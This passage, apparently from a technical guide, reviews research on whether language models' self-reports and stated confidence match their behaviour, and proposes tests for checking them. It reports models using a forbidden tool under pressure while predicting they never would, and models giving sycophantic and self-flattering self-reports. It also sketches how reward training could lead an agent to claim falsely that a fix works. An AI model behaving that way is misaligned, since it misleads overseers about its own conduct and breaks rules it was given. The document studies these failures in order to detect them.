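Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran this test on six small and mid-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the larger models with and without reasoning and counted each setting as a separate model, for a total of 12. Nine evaluations measured behaviour such as answering exam questions, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules.

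Each evaluation covers a range of situations. For sycophancy (giving in to users to please them), these are exam subjects. The model answers a question, the user insists that another option is right, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. The model also predicts how often it will do this in each subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so it shows whether the model predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0.

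The table gives the average correlation over all nine evaluations, and the correlation for the one that measured accuracy on exam questions.

| Basis of the prediction | All evaluations | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Model on itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
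| Model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions (average) | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Models predicted their own behaviour more accurately after seeing the questions, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" were then just as accurate. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was even more accurate, partly because averaging cancels some of the error in individual answers. It is fairer to compare one model's answers at a time. After seeing the questions, models gave answers that correlated only slightly more with their own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25).

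One possible explanation is that the models all behave alike, so that there is nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For exam accuracy, the share is only about 4%, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, so the lack of self-knowledge there means little. In another evaluation, the model works as an airline's agent while a customer demands something the airline's rules forbid. The share there is about 97%, so self-knowledge would be very useful, yet self-reports correlated with behaviour at only 0.01. Showing the model how each task began raised the correlation to 0.11. These figures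 are rough because they rest on only seven situations per model.

Blandfort and Pawar tested claims of ability more directly by having the six smaller models predict their own exam accuracy and that of the other five, identified by name. The average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.16 for predictions about themselves and 0.15 for predictions about others. Each of the other models predicted Llama 3.3's strengths and weaknesses better than Llama 3.3 did.

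One result may reflect some self-knowledge. When models described themselves after seeing the questions, their answers still had a correlation of 0.12 with their behaviour (interval 0.05 to 0.20) once the researchers removed what other models' behaviour could predict. However, this correlation could instead reflect something in the questions that affects AI models generally but that the other models' average did not capture.

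Asking a model about itself did clearly make its answers more flattering. When working from a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted exam accuracy 7 points higher for themselves. Their estimates of their own accuracy were still 8 points too low on average, perhaps because much of the text about AI in their training data concerned older, weaker systems. After seeing the questions, they overestimated their accuracy by 7 points.

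Larger models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was 0.02 higher for larger models (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a moderate improvement remains possible.

### Stability and validity

The models' answers in this study were stable. Blandfort and Pawar asked each question repeatedly and compared one half of the answers with the other. The split-half reliability was between 0.8 and 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

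Unreliable answers would have lowered the correlation with behaviour, but not nearly enough to explain these results. Random noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of each measure's reliability:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answers × reliability of behaviour)

The models' answers were consistent, but they had almost no correlation with the models' own behaviour. The observed correlation was 0.04, which is too low to be a true correlation of 0.5 weakened by unreliable measurement. The answers had a reliability of at least 0.8, and the researchers excluded cases in which the behaviour measurements had a reliability below 0.5, so a true correlation of 0.5 would have appeared as at least 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.32.

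PropensityBench, an evaluation that puts agents under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool, gives an extreme example of models misdescribing their own behaviour. When asked how often they would use the tool, all the models predicted 0% in every situation. The actual rate averaged 42% among the models whose behaviour varied enough to score.

Models also kept answering 0% when the question was reworded in most other ways. Llama 4 Maverick stopped doing so when the question used slang and added that models do this all the time, and its predictions then correlated at 0.47 with its behaviour. The same wording produced nothing useful in the other models tested. The added remark isn't irrelevant wording in Szeider's sense, since it is a claim about how models behave. Still, Maverick's answers were informative only after the rewording changed them.

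### Self-ratings from 25 models

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model knows in which situations it is more likely to do something. A buyer may care more about how models differ, such as whether the one that calls itself cautious is more cautious than the rest. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

Many earlier studies gave models personality questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour could simply mean that human traits don't describe language models well. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers revealed five traits, each a group of items on which models' scores rose and fell together.

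To measure behaviour, Contreras had each model reply five times to 20 ordinary prompts, producing 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. In this table, internal consistency is how well the items for a trait agree with one another, with a maximum of 1. The other columns are correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Internal consistency | Self-rating and human rating (95% interval) | Judges' rating and human rating |
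|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.97 | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was 0.09. The guardedness result is the most informative because people and judges largely agreed on which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average.

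Verbosity may be a partial exception. Models that rated themselves as more verbose tended to seem so to people, although the interval for this relationship includes zero. But self-rated verbosity correlated only weakly with how many words a model wrote (0.12, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.47), and 25 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Part of the problem is the word "verbosity", because the items were mainly about disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help. Self-ratings correlated at 0.35 with the number of such offers (interval 0.01 to 0.64). A model that calls itself verbose may therefore be somewhat more likely to end with "Would you like me to...?", but we can't conclude that its answers are longer.

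The high internal consistency also holds only for one type of question. Contreras compared direct statements ("I tend to...") with items in which the model chose what to do in a scenario. The two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07. The models may have answered the questionnaires in a manner they don't use in ordinary chat.

Another language model may not be a reliable check on a model's self-descriptions. For responsiveness, models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language-model judges but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference needs confirming in a larger sample, but it suggests that the self-ratings and the judges' ratings may both reflect an idea of a helpful assistant that people don't see in the replies.

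### How post-training shapes self-description

The models in Contreras' study consistently described themselves differently from one another, but these differences mostly didn't match their behaviour. The differences in self-description most likely came from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, studied how post-training affects what models say about their inner lives. They gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models, including 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training. The questionnaire measures two dimensions on scales from 0 to 1. One covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, with items such as "even little things can make me happy". The other covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as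 gaining power.

Scores for warmth and meaning rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20, and the average rose for all 11 organisations in the study. The format of the questions could explain part of the increase, because the post-trained models received them as a chat and the base models as plain text. In Šekrst's experiments, changing only the chat formatting affected how models described themselves.

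Average scores for self-reported distress and flaws hardly changed with post-training. But larger post-trained models scored lower than smaller ones (a correlation of −0.42 with size), while size made almost no difference among base models (0.11). One Qwen model with 35 billion parameters fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after post-training. It still scored about 0.45 when it answered as a typical person, so it could produce answers that reported distress and flaws but no longer gave them about itself.

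An earlier test of 41 models found that scores were very stable over eight months (a correlation of 0.93). Plisiecki and colleagues nevertheless treat the answers as evidence of how models learned in training to present themselves, not of whether they experience anything.

The questionnaire asks models about their experience, not whether they can fix bugs or how often they succeed, so the study can't show that post-training inflates claims of ability. But if training also rewarded confident claims of ability, those claims could become just as stable without becoming more accurate.

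### Can models predict their own answers better than other models can?

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge comes from narrower predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second word.

*Looking Inward*, by Binder and colleagues, uses a version of the self-against-other test in which both models get the same information. The researchers train model A to predict its own replies, then train model B to predict A's replies from the same record of A's behaviour. If A still predicts itself better than B does, it may be using information that isn't in the record. Researchers call this privileged access. Binder and colleagues found that models did have this advantage, but only on simple tasks. They had no success with more complex tasks or ones that differed from the training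 examples.

Later work has questioned whether the advantage comes from introspection. Model B may do worse only because it differs from A, which makes A harder to imitate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the concept-injection study, describes research in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones. A model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than this similarity would explain.

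*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes the same objection and tests models without training them to predict themselves. The researchers compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

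*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the training comparison with two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour and, separately, the other model's. Training improved the predictions considerably, but afterwards each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Training on records of behaviour can therefore make self-reports more accurate even without privileged access.

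Some results favour privileged access. The same paper cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found it when models predicted how hints would affect their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence "mixed".

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict properties of single replies, to test whether this would also improve their general self-descriptions. All four got better at this prediction task. Llama 3.3 went from 45.8% to 73.6% correct, where always giving the most common answer would score 43.2%. But the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models' general self-reports also showed little or no consistent improvement.

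Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because the model already computes something about its next reply while it processes the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that information. A rate over many situations isn't present in the model's activity on any single prompt. If that is right, an agent might learn to predict how it will respond to one bug report without learning how often it fixes such bugs. They haven't tested this explanation by looking inside a model. They also found that training a model on records of its behaviour can change that behaviour, so its new description may be partly out of date.

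### Testing self-knowledge without asking for it

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used two games, rather than self-reports, to test whether models could use knowledge of themselves. The method comes from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by skipping a difficult trial. The study tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025, with questions on science and general facts.

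In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. Before the game, the model is given the teammate's results on 50 other questions. A model that can predict which questions it will answer correctly should keep those and pass on the rest.

Most models did this to some extent. Ackerman compared each decision with whether the model had answered the question correctly in an earlier test, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. The highest correlation for any model was 0.3 with correctness and nearly 0.5 with the uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities. The visible signs often predicted the decisions at least as well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team beat both its own score and the teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions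 and 8.6 on another.

In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. It is told that the answer was wrong and to choose a different one. A model that can predict what it would normally say should avoid that answer every time. Because a new prompt alone can change a model's answer, Ackerman also ran a version in which the model was told only that its response had been lost.

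Many models changed their answers more often when told that they had been wrong, but the increase was at most about half of what perfect self-prediction would produce. Some models may have been picking an unlikely option or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that these strategies couldn't explain.

Ackerman acknowledges that models might have learned during post-training which kinds of questions they tend to answer correctly. If so, they could succeed at the games without using information about their internal state. The games also test competence on one question at a time, not general capability.

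## What tests should a report pass before anyone relies on it?

Szeider recommends a test for developers whose systems act on an agent's stated confidence. The developers choose the report they want to use, add something to the context that implies a change without making one, such as a "calibration complete" message, and measure whether the report shifts. A large shift is a reason not to use the report as it stands, but the lack of a shift is only a weak reason to use it, because an agent that always reports 7 will pass.

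In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that gave every answer 50% confidence had perfect calibration and stability but a sensitivity of 0. Some real models also give nearly the same confidence to most answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) asked seven small models trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, they stated 95 or more for 91.7% of the questions. Two never went below 50 in more than 500 questions. A message about calibration could hardly raise such scores, so these models might look very stable in Szeider's test.

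The seven steps below cover what that test leaves out. A report that fails an early step may not be worth checking against the rest.

### 1. Name the decision

Someone could use a report such as "I am 80% sure" to decide whether a person should review a fix, which of five fixes to keep, or which model to buy. The report needs a different property for each decision.

| Decision | What the report has to do | What to measure |
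|---|---|---|
| Accept this fix or have a person review it | Differ between good and bad fixes at the cut-off in use | Likelihood ratio at that cut-off |
| Keep one of several attempts at a task | Differ between good and bad attempts at that task | AUROC within each task |
| Estimate how many of next month's fixes will fail | Match the average success rate | Average stated confidence minus success rate |
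| Choose between models | Rank models as their success rates do | Correlation across models |

The last is the hardest to validate because each model counts as only one observation. Contreras calculates that about 50 models would be needed to detect a true correlation of 0.4 between self-ratings and behaviour with 80% power.

Xia and colleagues also describe which properties matter for which uses. A system that answers the public's questions mainly needs robustness, so that it declines the same questions when its prompts change. A system that passes hard cases to a stronger model needs sensitivity. Xia and colleagues consider ordinary calibration measures sufficient when the prompt is fixed and the answers vary little.

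The decision also sets the cut-off, and a report can fail at one cut-off and pass at another. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the confidence that dozens of models stated in their answers to multiple-choice questions. At a cut-off of 50, most models failed because they gave nearly all their answers, right or wrong, a confidence above 50. At a cut-off of 90 to 95, most passed. Cacioli therefore recommends testing at the cut-off the system will use.

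### 2. Check that the report moves with the task state

Szeider's task was impossible in every run, so the experiment couldn't show whether the ratings would change with success. A better test uses a solvable and an unsolvable version of each task, and runs both with and without the irrelevant message. The two versions should look alike and take about the same number of steps, but the agent must be able to discover the difference, for example by finding that a file it needs is missing. Otherwise, even an agent that accurately reports what it knows would give both versions the same ratings. The experimenter should randomize which runs get the message and when.

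Here are invented averages for an agent's stated confidence halfway through its task:

| Task | Neutral message | "Calibration complete" | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 78 | 84 | 6 |
| Unsolvable | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Effect of the task | 18 | 14 | |

On average, confidence is 16 points higher when the task is solvable and 8 points higher when the message is present. Szeider's design corresponds to the "unsolvable" row alone, so it can show the message's 10-point effect there but not that solvability affects confidence twice as much as the message does on average. The message also narrows the gap between solvable and unsolvable tasks from 18 points to 14.

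A report that fails semantic invariance can still support a particular decision. Suppose the system lets an agent continue only if its confidence reaches a cut-off. If every run matched its average, a cut-off of 65 would let the agent continue with the unsolvable task only when the message was present. With a cut-off of 75, the message would make no difference to whether it continued.

Real runs scatter around their averages, though, so even a cut-off of 75 isn't completely safe. If the scores for each combination follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, these are the shares of runs that continue:

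| Cut-off | Message | Solvable | Unsolvable | Likelihood ratio for "solvable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Neutral | 90% | 31% | 2.9 |
| 65 | "Calibration complete" | 97% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 75 | Neutral | 62% | 7% | 9.2 |
| 75 | "Calibration complete" | 82% | 31% | 2.6 |

At a cut-off of 75, the message more than quadruples the share of unsolvable runs that continue. A score above the cut-off is still evidence that the task is solvable, but much weaker evidence. The averages alone don't show this, so testers should count the runs on each side of the cut-off.

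### 3. Check that irrelevant wording doesn't move it

Testing one message isn't enough, because Szeider's example is in a published paper and a model could learn to ignore that sentence while still responding to others. Testers should use several kinds of text that the agent might encounter in real use, such as logs from another job, praise or a tool description that promises better focus. They should also compare success rates with and without the added text, because a fall in confidence is justified if the text makes the model less accurate.

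A statistically insignificant shift doesn't prove that the report is stable, because the data may be just as compatible with a large shift as with no shift.

Two of Szeider's results for GPT-5.1 illustrate why a non-significant change is evidence of stability only if its confidence interval is narrow. When the model was told to ignore the framing, its strain rating fell by more than in the main experiment. That change was not significant, but its 95% interval, from −1.89 to +0.93 points, is too wide to show that the rating was stable. When only the tool's response was soothing, the change was also not significant, and the interval of −0.25 to +0.25 is evidence that the rating was stable.

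If "no significant shift" counted as a pass, a developer could pass almost any report by running very few trials. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any shift is small. The tester chooses δ, the largest shift that wouldn't matter for the decision, then tests two hypotheses: that the true shift is at least δ upwards, and that it is at least δ downwards. The report passes only if the tester can reject both at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. With δ set to half a point on the strain scale, GPT-5.1 would pass for the soothing response and fail for the instruction.

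Xia and colleagues include a similar tolerance in their definition of robustness, which allows confidence in the same answer to vary by no more than ε across equivalent prompts. If ε is 5 points out of 100, a model must score at least 0.975 on their robustness measure to meet the definition. GPT-4o scores 0.962, so it does not meet the definition at that tolerance.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If there is no true shift, the number of independent runs needed for each wording is approximately

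n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.645)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. One 1.645 comes from the 5% level and the other from requiring a 90% chance of passing. To bound the shift within 5 points when σ is 20, n is 346, so the test takes about 350 runs per wording and 700 in total. With ten runs per wording, the number Szeider used, the same calculation gives a bound of about 30 points. If the message has a true effect of 2 points, which the tester would accept, the requirement rises to about 760 runs per wording, because less room remains before the limit.

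Testers can't count several scores from one run as independent runs, but they need far fewer runs if they give the agent the same tasks with both wordings. If a task's two scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 70 tasks are enough, each run once with each wording, because the differences between tasks cancel out.

### 4. Check that asking doesn't create the answer

Asking an AI system for a report can affect its work as well as the report. Testers can check for an effect on the work by leaving the request out of a randomly chosen half of the runs and comparing the results.

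Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with instruction-tuned models. The average probability of the chosen answer was 87.5% when they asked for confidence and 88.1% when they didn't. The difference isn't significant, and the published test statistic implies a 90% interval from about −1.7 to +0.5 points. The two averages would therefore pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 2 points, so here the data also support the stronger conclusion that asking has little effect, at least on the average.

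The wording of a request for confidence ratings can sharply lower a model's accuracy. In a second version of Cacioli's trivia test, the prompt told the small models to classify their confidence using one of ten phrases and to give no reasoning. Five models that had answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly in the first version scored below 5% in the second. A tester who looked only at the confidence ratings would have missed the drop.

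Asking about an internal state may also change it, as it did in *Don't Ask*. Asking in a copy of the conversation keeps the question from affecting the agent's later work, but the answer may still describe the state as changed by the question.

Sometimes a recorded confidence score comes from the software that collects it, not from the model. In Cacioli's data for the open model gpt-oss-120b, 980 of 1,500 confidence scores were a default of 50, which the software filled in when it couldn't find a number in the model's reply. In another test, the software recorded DeepSeek-R1 as confident in 71 answers that it had declined to give, and the grader marked them wrong. The first version of *Screen Before You Interpret* therefore reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, which Cacioli later corrected. Testers should read some of the original replies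 before they analyse any scores.

### 5. Compare it with a prediction from outside the model

A report can correlate with success and still add nothing to what the user already knows. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 of 100 styling jobs and 40 of 100 database jobs, and reports an 85% chance of success for every styling job and 60% for every database job. These estimates have an AUROC of 0.71, better than chance, but they only indicate the type of job, which anyone can read in the task description.

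*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a line of research on whether models predict their own behaviour better than observers with the same data, which the self-against-other test also tries to establish. A developer doesn't need the report to come from privileged access, but it should improve on the best simple prediction from outside. Testers can build that prediction from the type of task, its length and the agent's past success rate, then add the report and see whether the AUROC rises on new tasks. If it doesn't, the outside prediction is the better choice, because soothing text in the agent's context can't change the type of task or the agent's record. Hathidara found that even step number and output length can predict success better than a trained agent's confidence.

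### 6. Validate on held-out outcomes

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a model's stated confidence before it controls any decision, using held-out tasks that nobody used to write the prompt, choose the cut-off or recalibrate the scores. They advise against using the scores for fine distinctions if most are 9s and 10s. If the scores are spread out and tend to be higher for correct answers, they can be used to rank or weight answers but shouldn't be treated as probabilities. Developers who can see the model's answer probabilities can also flag answers with high stated confidence but a low probability.

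For yes-or-no decisions, Cacioli's screen measures how often the model is confident when it is wrong and how often it isn't confident when it is right. A confidence signal fails if the first rate is at least 95%, if the second is at least 50% or if confidence is more common on wrong answers than on right ones, provided there is enough data to be sure. It passes only if confidence is measurably more common on right answers than on wrong ones. Cacioli added this condition because the earlier rules had passed a simulated model that expressed confidence at random about half the time.

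Cacioli applied the screen to 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models answered 452 two-choice questions and decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Fifteen passed. DeepSeek-R1 failed because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers. The other four were indeterminate. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but 24 errors are too few to establish that it is confident in everything.

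Establishing this takes 35 errors if the model keeps all of them, and 139 if it keeps 95%. A model that is right 92% of the time would need to answer about 440 questions to make 35 errors, and about 1,740 to make 139. The more accurate a model becomes, the more questions it takes to find out whether its confidence gives any warning of the remaining errors. Cacioli's results were also unstable. When he used random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 verdicts reliably stayed the same. He settled some of the rules after seeing these data, so the verdicts describe how the models did on the screen but don't validate it.

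Small samples cause similar trouble for correlations. Zhang and colleagues compared samples of 200 questions with much larger sets and found that about 94% of the estimates were within 0.10 of the full result. An error of 0.10 is large relative to the average correlation between stated confidence and answer probability in their study, which was only 0.135.

The held-out tasks should also resemble the real ones. Across Cacioli's models, how well decisions to keep or withdraw answers followed correctness was almost unrelated to how well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on a standard exam benchmark (a rank correlation of −0.07). The timing of the question can matter too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that a detailed questionnaire could predict a model's behaviour within the same session about as well as people's intentions predict their behaviour.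 When the questionnaire and the behaviour came from separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but hardly changed for honesty. A report that passes when collected at the end of a job may therefore fail when collected in a fresh chat.

### 7. Repeat the tests when the model or its rewards change

A model's self-reports can get worse from one version to the next. Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between stated confidence and answer probability fell from 0.340 in the Qwen2.5 base models to 0.218 in the Qwen3 base models. Expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed, going from 0.144 to 0.151, so a developer who monitored only ECE would have missed the decline. In the 14-billion-parameter models, the scores also became less spread out. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, however, the correlation rose from 0.057 to 0.126.

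Šekrst shows how training can produce a self-description. The models' standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the text they first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Training on those dialogues made the models describe themselves as AI by default, and training on preferences then suppressed their claims to have an inner life. These were small models and the reports were about consciousness, but a stage of training could also change how often an agent writes "I am 95% sure" without changing how often it is right.

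The risk is greatest when the report itself earns reward. Suppose an agent writes "the fix works" after 95% of its good fixes and 5% of its bad ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 19. Its developer then trains it on runs that users accepted, and users accept more runs that end with that claim. If the agent now makes the claim after 99% of good fixes and 60% of bad ones, the ratio falls to 1.65, although it reports good fixes more reliably and nobody intended to reward false reports. The same thing can happen without direct training on the report if a system sends more work to confident agents and later learns from that work.

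Testers should therefore repeat the outcome test after such a change, using outcomes that did not affect the reward. Rewarding accuracy is less of a problem than rewarding good news, but a model may still learn to say what convinces the judge rather than what is true.

### When a direct check is cheaper

This testing costs money and requires a set of tasks with known outcomes. It isn't worth doing if a developer can cheaply check the outcome of every task. For example, running the checkout shows whether the crash is gone, and a log shows whether an agent opened all 240 files. A program like FaithDetector can compare the log with the agent's report.

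A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. Let V be the cost of testing the report, k the cost of checking one task directly, e the share of tasks on which relying on the report lets through an error that the check would have caught, and w the cost of such an error. The report pays for itself after

N = V / (k − e × w)

tasks. If testing costs $1,000, a direct check costs $2 and the report lets through errors worth $50 on 3% of tasks, then each use of the report saves $0.50 and the testing pays off after 2,000 tasks. If a direct check costs $1.50 or less, it never does. The developer must also spend the $1,000 again for each new version of the model, so a report can be accurate and still not be worth the trouble if versions change every few hundred tasks.

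Reports are most useful when outcomes are hard to check or arrive late. An agent's estimate before it starts a job has no outcome to be checked against yet, and some faults only appear after weeks of use. In these cases, a developer can check all the low-confidence results and a random sample of the others. The random sample also shows whether the reports are still reliable, which checking only the low-confidence results can't do.

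### Reports nobody can check

A report like "this is frustrating" has no outcome to hold out, so testers cannot carry out step 6. They can still vary the wording, compare the report with what an outsider would predict, and look at how training produced it. Šekrst sets two conditions for treating such a report as evidence of the state it describes. The report must be about the system that gives it, and it must depend on that state.

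Models can fail even the first condition. When Šekrst asked one trained model to write its own diary, the model described a typical human day. The second condition applies to denials as well as claims. If a company trains a model to say that it has no feelings, that denial is no better evidence than a trained claim that it does. This matters because companies already collect such reports. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to interviewing its models before it retires them and recording their preferences.

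Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can test the second condition more directly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests whether a report about behaviour has the same cause inside the model as the behaviour itself, so nobody has to judge whether the report is true. The study trained small add-ons to a language model on decisions alone, not on descriptions of the preferences behind them. Some of the resulting models still reported those preferences faithfully, and in these models the preferences were represented in the same place as the parts that seemed to produce the report.

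This method worked for simple preferences in one family of models, and it distinguishes groups of models rather than individual ones, so it can't yet certify the model a company wants to use. Intervening on a model can also make it more likely to answer "yes" in general, according to research cited in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, so a "yes" to "did you notice a change?" may not be evidence that the model noticed one. Asking unrelated yes-or-no questions during the same intervention would show how large that effect is.

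Even if a strain report passes these tests, nobody can calculate its likelihood ratio for strain, because that would require knowing independently when the model is under strain. Developers can instead calculate the ratio for something observable that might accompany strain, such as an agent being stuck or about to cheat on a test. They could then treat a high strain rating as a reason to read the agent's log.
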